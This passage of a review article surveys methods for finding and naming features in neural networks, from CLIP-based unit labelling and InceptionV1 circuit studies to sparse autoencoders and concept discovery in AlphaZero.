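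This effect can be large. Suppose the right word for a unit scores 3.5 standard deviations above the average word, and the scores of wrong words vary independently according to a normal distribution. The right word then scores higher than all the wrong words about 79% of the time if there are 1,000 of them, but only about 1% of the time if there are 20,000. The scores of real words aren't independent, and longer lists improved the output-layer results, so the gain from including better words can outweigh the noise, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

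CLIP also has to be able to tell the word apart from similar words. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. Both "zebra" and "stripes" fit a photograph of a zebra, and CLIP-Dissect compares words with whole images, ignoring where the unit is active. Kuroki and Yamasaki likewise found that CLIP tends to be influenced by an image's prominent features and has difficulty with finer ones.

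CE-FAM combines many activation maps to locate a concept. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a stronger model of the same kind, raised the share of Broden concepts that CE-FAM located reasonably well in a ResNet-50 from 25% to 30%. The ResNet-50 itself had not changed, so it already contained some of the concepts that the CLIP-based description had missed.

Training captions set a further limit. Oikarinen and Weng found a unit that responded to white backgrounds, but CLIP-Dissect missed this concept entirely. They attribute this to the method's difficulty in focusing on the background, but captions are probably also a cause, since few people write "white background" under a photograph. They expect similar trouble with specialised pictures, such as astronomical images.

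This limit is especially clear in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which describes directions found by sparse autoencoders. The explaining language model receives written captions of image patches and the activation on each patch, but no images. In one example, a patch captioned as a lush, grassy field had an activation of 5 out of 10, and one captioned as a blue sky with white clouds had 6. If the direction responds to a texture that both patches share but neither caption mentions, the language model has no way to infer it.

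### Describing what has no word

A defender of free text could reply that language can describe a concept that has no word of its own by combining existing words. Broden had no label for the corner of a room, but the phrase "the corner of a room" is clear. MILAN produced the description "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" for one unit, a concept that no single word names.

This reply is right about many of the gaps in Broden. Researchers have mostly cited missing concepts that they could describe in a few words, since others would be hard to give as examples.

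In practice, the programs use little of this freedom. In Hernandez and colleagues' tests, MILAN used only 1,002 different words across more than 50,000 descriptions of units, fewer than the number of concepts in Broden. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, while the human ones averaged 4.5 and used about 4,600 different words. MILAN could combine words, but it missed the cupcakes in a unit for dog faces and cupcakes, and it called another unit "noodle dishes" when people had seen animals, food and instruments. Oikarinen and Weng tried combining two words at a time, but only from the 100 best single words for each unit, so they could not find phrases whose words fit the unit badly on their own.

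A useful description of a feature is short enough to understand and predicts how the unit will respond to new images. Reading out all 75 weights of a first-layer filter would give a complete description in English, but nobody could use it to predict which photographs activate the unit.

Using a cut-off based on their own ratings, Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20–30% of the units in their two networks have no simple explanation. They also found that descriptions usually fit the 0.1% of images that activated a unit most strongly, but the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Some units without a simple explanation may be polysemantic, and each of their features might be easy to describe separately. Others may respond to a single feature that people have never noticed, which a model trained on people's captions would struggle to identify.

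## Finding features without a concept list: InceptionV1, image clustering and sparse autoencoders

Network Dissection, TCAV and CLIP-Dissect all start with concepts that people supply and look for them in the network. Researchers can also pick out a unit or direction first and then try to work out what it responds to. They still have to recognise the feature, but they don't have to think of it beforehand.

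### Studying InceptionV1 unit by unit

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They believe the typical unit is understandable, though often not at first sight (*Zoom In*, 2020). *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) sorts the units of the network's first five layers into groups, such as edge detectors and texture detectors.

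Their best-studied group is the curve detectors in the fifth of these layers, mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one particular orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

1. An algorithm that starts with random noise and changes the image to raise the unit's activation ends up drawing curves.
2. Photographs that activate the unit strongly contain curves in the right orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
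3. Artificial curves activate the unit, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
4. As a photograph of a curve rotates, the unit's activation falls and that of the unit for the next orientation rises.
5. The weights leading into the unit form an understandable method of detecting curves.
6. Later units that use it detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the researchers set the weights of a replacement by hand, it behaved much like the original.

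The last test is the most demanding, because a replacement based on a wrong idea of how the unit works would probably have behaved differently. None of the seven tests needs images with concept labels. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the unit could still respond to something else that is rare or has a weaker effect on it.

### High-low frequency detectors

One might expect to find curve detectors, since neuroscientists already knew of similar cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a group of 15 units that the researchers had not expected, in the previous layer, mixed3a.

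A region of an image has high spatial frequency if its brightness changes over short distances, as in fur or small print, and low spatial frequency if its brightness changes gradually, as in a blurred background. A high-low frequency detector responds to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. One such unit responded to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, and also to the boundary between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. Each unit responds to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 units cover all 360 degrees.

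The researchers worked out how the network builds these units from the weights. The earlier units with the strongest connections to them fell into two groups, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures. The same two groups served every detector, in different spatial arrangements. If H and L are the activations of the two groups, a detector for high frequency on the left calculates roughly

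H(left) − L(left) + L(right) − H(right)

and ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

| Left side | Right side | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | Low frequency | 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Low frequency | High frequency | 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| High frequency | High frequency | 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Low frequency | Low frequency | 0 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

To check this, the researchers made artificial images with a different frequency on each side and varied the orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. The detectors responded as predicted. The two groups of earlier units responded to frequency and mostly not to orientation, as the calculation requires.

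The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Many of these later units respond similarly whichever side has the high frequency, which makes sense for finding an object's edge because the background may be on either side.

The researchers also found such units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always 29% to 33% of the way through the network. The feature is therefore not unique to InceptionV1, though Olah and colleagues describe their own evidence that networks share features as anecdotal.

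Broden has no label for this feature, and a dataset of that type probably could not have had one. People who label images outline things or name the texture of a whole image. This feature is a relation between two neighbouring regions, which can belong to almost any pair of things. To label it, someone would have had to mark every border between a detailed area and a smooth one, and nobody had a reason to do so before they knew that networks detect it. Network Dissection would most likely have left the units unlabelled or named them after some object with fuzzy edges.

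Once researchers understood high-low frequency detectors, they could describe the feature in one sentence, and photographers already had a word, "bokeh", for the look of an out-of-focus background. The detectors are good evidence that concept lists leave out features people can understand, but they aren't evidence about features people can't understand, because nobody could have written an article explaining one.

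### Similar cells in mice

Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that animals might also have high-low frequency detectors. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since reported cells that they consider a close parallel.

They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. They then used these models to generate, for each neuron, 20 images that should all activate it strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, compared with the 85% the models had predicted.

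For many neurons, the 20 images had two parts, one that always showed the same pattern and another that showed different pieces of a single texture. In 77% of neurons, the texture had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed pattern.

Ding and colleagues also took photographs of birds and replaced both the bird and the background with stripes. For 99.1% of 1,200 neurons, the most activating image included the boundary between bird and background. The stripes on either side of the boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

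The similarity is only partial. The mouse neurons need a particular pattern in the fixed part, while the InceptionV1 units respond to low frequencies in general. The high-low units are also a small group within their layer, whereas nearly all of the mouse neurons responded most to boundaries of some kind. The researchers ran the striped-bird test only on their models of the neurons.

The models were convolutional networks, so they might have introduced features typical of such networks. This is less likely given how the living mice responded to the generated images, and given that a model with a different architecture produced similar images. The study is decent evidence that brains and artificial networks both use differences in frequency to find boundaries, but it is less clear whether mice have high-low frequency detectors in the strict sense.

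### Clustering pieces of images

Few people can spend thousands of hours on one network. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the search with a method called ACE, which looks for the concepts that matter to one class:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut each into segments three times over, into 15 large pieces, 50 medium ones and 80 small ones.
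2. Enlarge every segment to the size of a normal image, run it through the network and record the activations of a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations. Keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
4. Use each remaining cluster as a set of concept images for TCAV, and rank the clusters by their scores.

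With image clustering, nobody has to choose the example images by hand, as TCAV required. This requirement was TCAV's main limitation. In the Inception V3 classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and a TCAV user might never have thought to test for jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training photographs of basketball and found jerseys in 48 of them.

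"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" reports a test in which 30 people looked for the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts from Broden. In a second test, they judged a cluster more meaningful than a random set of segments 95.6% of the time. They agreed less on what the images in a cluster had in common. When they described the cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym of it.

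The clusters also affected the network's classifications. Given only the segments from the five most important concepts, the network kept roughly 80% of its accuracy. Without those segments, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues then pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

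ACE avoids the concept list but makes its own assumptions about what a concept is. It cuts 50 photographs into 145 segments each, for a total of 7,250, and keeps at most 1,000 of them in 25 clusters of 40. This discards at least 86% of the segments, including any feature that is rare within the class. Some of the remaining clusters look incoherent to people. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that this may be a fault of the method, or that things can be similar to a network without being similar to people. They report that no incoherent cluster was among the five most important for a class.

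ACE would also have trouble with high-low frequency detectors. Segmentation groups neighbouring pixels that look alike, so it tends to separate a furry animal from the blurred background, and neither segment contains the boundary that the detectors respond to. More generally, as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge, ACE can find only concepts that take the form of a group of pixels.

### From clusters to mixtures

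ACE assigns each image segment to one cluster, although a segment can easily show two concepts. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes a successor, ICE, that replaced clustering with matrix factorization and produced concepts that people found easier to interpret. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea further.

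CRAFT takes random rectangular crops from the images that a network assigns to a class, whether or not the network is right. It records the activations of each crop and puts them in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per unit. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

where every number in U and W must be zero or more. Each column of W is a direction, which serves as a concept, and U lists how much of each concept is in each crop.

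Suppose a layer has three units, and CRAFT finds the directions (2, 0, 1) for "saw blade" and (0, 3, 1) for "jeans". A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is then two parts saw blade and one part jeans, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). ACE would have to put a segment like this in one cluster or the other.

If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the procedure in an earlier layer to find narrower concepts, since the network may not yet have merged different things there. 73 people judged whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one, and they chose the narrower one about three quarters of the time.

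Fel and colleagues also replaced the TCAV score. They repeatedly multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, then calculate how much of the variance in the class score each concept accounts for. If the score is 3a + b, where a and b are the random amounts of two concepts, the first accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance and the second for 10%. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1.0.

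In one example from Fel and colleagues, a ResNet classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what they describe as ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. Few people would think to include ski pants in a list of concepts to test for "shovel".

To find out whether the concepts help people, the researchers measured how well participants could predict a classifier's answers on new images. A score of 1 means an explanation made no difference, and a higher score means it helped.

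| Classification task | Best saliency map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two species of fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped participants a lot on the husky and wolf task, where the classifier had a bias for them to discover. On the fox task, participants who saw concepts from ACE or CRAFT did worse than those who saw no explanation. Fel and colleagues chose the fox task to represent complex failures, so explanations may be most useful in cases like this one.

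CRAFT describes a class with far fewer concepts than the layer has units. This makes the result easy to read, but it can't be a full inventory if the layer has more features than units.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues found evidence that layers hold more features than they have units. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An image generated to activate it shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal rather than something cats and cars share.

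Olah and colleagues also found a layer with a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads "car" over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a unit of its own. This is an example of superposition, which they think saves units for more important tasks.

A small example shows how two units can hold three features. Suppose the activations can be negative, and the features have the directions

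a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

which point to three evenly spaced places on a circle. To read off a feature, a later layer calculates the weighted sum for its direction and applies ReLU. If only feature a is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for b and c, which become zero. The later layer correctly detects only a.

If a and b are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The later layer detects the right features, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at a time, as with cars and dogs, which seldom appear in the same small part of a photograph.

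Larger layers have room for many more features. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. An inventory of single units would describe most of these features badly, because each unit contributes to many of them.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe the standard form. From a vector of activations x, the autoencoder calculates a longer list of numbers z, most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

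x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L

where each d is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. The basic version learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity in z. λ sets the strength of this second penalty. Without the second penalty, an autoencoder with more directions than units could reconstruct the activations perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z.

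The method relies on the assumption that the network's real features are the ones that allow the sparsest description, which isn't always true. Suppose beaks have the direction (1, 0) and feathers have (0, 1), and both are fully present in an image. Representing them separately gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (all directions have length 1). A single direction for "beak with feathers", (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 1.41. If beaks and feathers nearly always occur together, training will favour the merged direction even if the rest of the network uses them as separate features.

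Klotz and colleagues list this merging among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. One concept can also split into several directions. In a third kind of failure, a general direction stops responding to certain cases because a more specialised direction responds to them instead.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers of InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues had studied by hand. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as the layers had units, and learned from about five billion activation vectors. These vectors came from InceptionV1's own training images, which were unlikely to lack anything the network had learned to detect.

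Olah and colleagues had written that the curve detectors jointly cover every orientation. Gorton tested them with artificial curves and found orientations to which no unit responded. The autoencoder learned some directions that matched the known curve detectors and others that covered several of the missing orientations. Even the most carefully studied group of units was therefore incomplete, because the network represents some curve detectors only as combinations of units.

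This is better evidence than a new direction that merely looks meaningful, because the gaps in the series implied which features were missing, and Gorton could test the new directions with the same artificial curves researchers had used on the units.

Other directions explained previously confusing units. Olah et al. couldn't place one unit in any of their groups, but the autoencoder split it into several features, including changes in brightness at various angles and contrasts in colour. It also split a unit that responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

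The autoencoder did less well with a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations. It found a direction for each orientation, but also a third that responded to both, as the unit did. Gorton suspected that this third direction was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the third direction's highest activation fell, and those of the two single-orientation directions rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the inventory depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

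Gorton calls the article a very early report and presents examples without counting how many directions are interpretable. InceptionV1 processes the two later layers studied in several parallel branches, and the autoencoders for these layers covered only one branch each because Gorton had expected most features to stay within a single branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so these autoencoders must have missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed this up and found examples of superposition across layers. It suggests automated descriptions as a next step towards understanding the whole network.

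### Comparing learned directions with human labels

Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on newer vision models. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes using them for scientific discovery beyond the models themselves, while *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) emphasises features that researchers can test. Each model yields thousands of directions, so researchers need to check whether they mean anything. Klotz and colleagues did this for autoencoders trained on CLIP and on DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels.

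For each concept that people had labelled, they looked for a small group of directions such that at least one is active whenever the concept is present. They scored the match by

F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 20 images show a concept, and the autoencoder splits it into two directions, each active on a different 10 of those images and on no others. Either direction alone has an F₁ of 20 / (20 + 0 + 10) = 0.67, while the two together have an F₁ of 1. Matching each concept to one direction, as Network Dissection does with units, would underrate such an autoencoder.

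The procedure can join directions only with OR, which doesn't suit every case of splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an autoencoder might split into one direction for stripes and another for bellies. These would have to be joined with AND. An image of a bird with striped wings and a plain belly would activate both directions, and joining them with OR would only add more false alarms.

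A statistical match can also arise because two things often occur together. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues created pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If the match is right, the directions for "striped" should become active in the second image and those for "plain" should become inactive.

Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but did worse on these pairs. Part of the better match is due to chance, because a larger set of directions is more likely to contain one that happens to fit a given label. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an autoencoder with random weights. Most of the other interpretability measures they tried couldn't reliably tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so high scores on those measures are somewhat suspect.

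They recommend autoencoders of moderate size as a compromise between the two tests. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants directions that correspond to human concepts. But they define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people have labelled, and average the matching score over those concepts. An autoencoder can also find directions for features outside the concept list, such as high-low frequency transitions, but these would add nothing to its score.

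### Different answers from the same activations

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites an article called "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features". If two autoencoders trained on the same network learn different features, it is hard to say that either set is the network's features.

Methods like these often have several good solutions. For example, the activation vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) can all be rebuilt exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They can also be rebuilt exactly from (2, 1) and (1, 2), since a third of each adds up to (1, 1). Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization in CRAFT generally isn't unique for this reason.

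A preference for sparse descriptions would favor the second pair of directions in this example, because it needs only four non-zero amounts to describe the three vectors, while the first pair needs six. With thousands of directions, though, there are many solutions that are about equally sparse, and training may reach any of them because it starts from random weights. The directions also depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small one might learn a single direction for the sea, while a larger one might learn separate directions for calm, wavy and shiny water. ACE found a separate cluster for each of these three kinds of water, but Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network treats them as different things.

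Inventories from different autoencoder runs can all be accurate if they differ only in detail, just as "sea" and "wavy sea" can both correctly describe a photograph. But if one run merges beaks with feathers and another keeps them apart, researchers still need to find out which the network does. It is better to train several autoencoders and trust the directions that keep reappearing. Researchers can also remove a direction and check whether the network's answers change as its description predicts, the same test they use on single units.

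### What the reconstruction leaves out

Sparse autoencoders have an advantage over the other inventories, because their reconstruction error measures how much of a layer's activity they leave out. Network Dissection can count the units it leaves unlabeled, but it can't measure how much its labels leave out about the other units.

A sparse autoencoder can have a low error and still miss features. If it accounts for 95% of the variance in a layer of 512 units, the remaining 5% equals the variance of about 26 average units. A rarely active feature, such as one for a hospital tag on an X-ray, adds so little to the total variance that the autoencoder could miss it completely and the error would still be low. Gorton's training method may have made the autoencoders more likely to miss weak features, because it used large activations more often than small ones to save computing time.

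A more useful check is to run the rest of the network on x̂ instead of x. If the network's answers change, the autoencoder has left out something the network uses. Answers that stay the same on ordinary photographs may still change on unusual ones, so the check should include photographs on which the network makes mistakes.

### Who names the directions

Even a perfect set of directions would be unlabelled, so a person or a language model would have to describe each one from the images that activate it. All the difficulties of describing units apply here too. The images that activate a direction most strongly can mislead, so Gorton sampled images from ten levels of activation. With thousands of directions per layer, researchers may also be tempted to publish only the ones that are easy to recognise.

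Naming features last still has an advantage, because a direction that nobody can describe stays in the inventory with its images and its measurable effects on the network. Someone may understand it later, as happened with the high-low frequency detectors.

But recognizing a feature still depends on what people already know. Gorton could identify the new curve detectors because there were known ones on either side of each gap. A direction that belongs to no known family has no such neighbors, so a person looking at its top images may see nothing in common among them and conclude that the autoencoder failed.

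## AlphaZero: known chess concepts and concepts outside human play

When nobody can say what a direction responds to, the network may have learned something that people don't know, or the method that found the direction may have failed. These two cases are hard to tell apart with photographs but easier with chess, because strong players can study an unfamiliar idea, try it on new positions, and compare their moves with those of a program that plays better than they do.

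DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Image classifiers learn from photographs that people took and sorted into classes, so they may acquire nameable concepts from the way people chose the data. If AlphaZero represents the concepts that human players use, it must have acquired them in some other way, presumably because they help to win games.

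In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for known chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik is a former world chess champion.

AlphaZero's network is convolutional and takes the board as an 8 by 8 image. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain that each square has 119 numbers instead of three colour values. One number is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on that square and 0 otherwise. Others describe the remaining pieces, the previous seven positions and details such as the right to castle. The main part of the network has 20 blocks of layers. Each block produces 256 activation maps of 8 by 8, or 16,384 activations.

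The network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During a game, a search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

### An inventory of chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a small computer program that takes a chess position and returns a number. The program for "bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on light squares and another on dark squares. Such programs can easily label 100,000 positions without anyone outlining anything by hand.

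They wrote 116 such programs, for things like pins, forks and pawn patterns. They also used the components of the formula that Stockfish 8, another strong chess program, applies to evaluate a position. These include material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space.

For each concept, they trained a linear probe on each block of the network and repeated this at many stages of AlphaZero's training. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

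r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

After AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored more than 0.75 at the tenth block, which means its squared error was less than a quarter of the error from guessing the average. Most probes did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network, so training had made the concepts easier for probes to detect.

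Many scores rose sharply at around 32,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win from a few of the concepts. Together with its choice of opening moves, this gives a rough timetable:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space began to help predict AlphaZero's estimate |
| 10,000–30,000 | AlphaZero learned most of the importance of material |
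| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replaced a nearly even spread over all moves |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility became much more important |
| 128,000 onwards | The relative values of the pieces approached those that players use |

Before seeing any of these results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions, and it lost all 100 games against the version at 32,000. The main improvement he saw between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. A probe can't show that a network uses a concept, but Kramnik's separate assessment, based on how AlphaZero played, gave much the same order of learning.

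### What the list left out

The probe scores typically stopped rising after about the tenth of the 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that "our concept set is only probing earlier layers of the network". The later blocks may mostly select moves, or they may compute features outside the concept set. The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without a predefined list of concepts, much as CRAFT does for images. They could interpret some of the patterns, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained.

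A concept can also become harder to find as the network improves. The match between AlphaZero's activations and Stockfish's "threats" rose during training and then fell. AlphaZero may have come to assess threats differently from the people who wrote Stockfish's formula, or it may have kept the same information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that a disproportionate number of the low-scoring concepts involved pawns. They suggest that the penalty on the probe's weights may be responsible, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. The network could therefore represent some of these concepts even though the inventory missed them.

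McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches through exchanges of pieces before it applies its formula, so the formula doesn't need to allow for a capture that is about to happen, but AlphaZero's network apparently does.

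Mistakes like these can reveal that a network has information that a human definition leaves out. But somebody still has to recognise what the positions have in common. This is easy when a queen is about to be captured, but it would be much harder if the positions shared an idea that no player had ever used.

The probe positions also limited what the study could find, because they all came from a database of human games. The study would miss a feature that is active only in positions that people never reach, just as a test on indoor photographs would miss a snow detector.

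### Finding directions from preferred lines of play

McGrath and colleagues end by asking whether one can go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which has several of the same authors, takes up this question. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

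They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares many possible lines of play. If AlphaZero prefers one line to another, the preferred line may contain more of something that AlphaZero values. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a direction v along which the activations are higher in the preferred line. They minimised

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

under the condition that, for every position t in the two lines,

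v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ is a layer's activations in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activations in the rejected one. Minimising the sum keeps most of the weights at zero. This optimization problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is best only among nearby solutions.

Suppose a layer has three activations:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
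| After one move | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| After two moves | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 3) |

A direction with all weights at zero would satisfy the condition as written, so suppose the preferred line must also score at least 1 higher each time. The solution is then v = (1, 0, 0), which scores 1 higher after one move and 2 higher after two. The third activation is also higher in the preferred line both times, but it would need a weight of 2 to meet the condition. The calculation uses no concept labels, so the resulting direction has no name.

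Schut and colleagues added more rejected lines that branch off after one or more moves, which narrows down the possible directions. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

To decide which layers to search, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran positions from both through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, and in layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. On the raw boards, the counts were almost equal (728 and 730).

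Schut and colleagues treat these counts as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The differences of about 5% and 3% fit the idea that AlphaZero's games contain extra concepts. But the counts include every independent direction, whether or not it corresponds to anything useful in chess.

### Testing for teachability and novelty

A direction found from thousands of activations and only a few lines of play can easily fit one position without applying to others. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn from each direction.

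They first collected other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The concept counted as teachable if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

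After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students performed as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so they must have learned something beyond the one concept. The prototypes may have been more instructive positions in general, which would make the experiment weaker evidence that each direction stands for a distinct idea.

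The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, to find concepts that AlphaZero learned late. The two versions were 75 points apart in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games:

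novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers repeated the comparison with different numbers of main directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error every time. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

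This test is more objective than asking a player whether an idea feels new, but it is biased. The candidate directions came from AlphaZero's games, so they are probably easier to reconstruct from those games than from human games. Even a direction for a familiar concept such as king safety might pass if it came from the same positions. The score therefore measures how typical a direction is of AlphaZero's games, and a concept people already know could also be typical of them.

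The teachability filter would also tend to discard any concepts in AlphaZero that are very hard to learn. Some of the rejected directions were surely useless, but others may represent real concepts that a student can't learn from a small set of examples.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase:

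1. The grandmaster tried to find the best move in each puzzle.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

They received no names or descriptions of the concepts at any point. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
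|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16 but not for 7 of 15.

All four improved, and the combined share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If a coin toss decided whether each of those ten changed scores rose or fell, at least eight would rise about 5% of the time.

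Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

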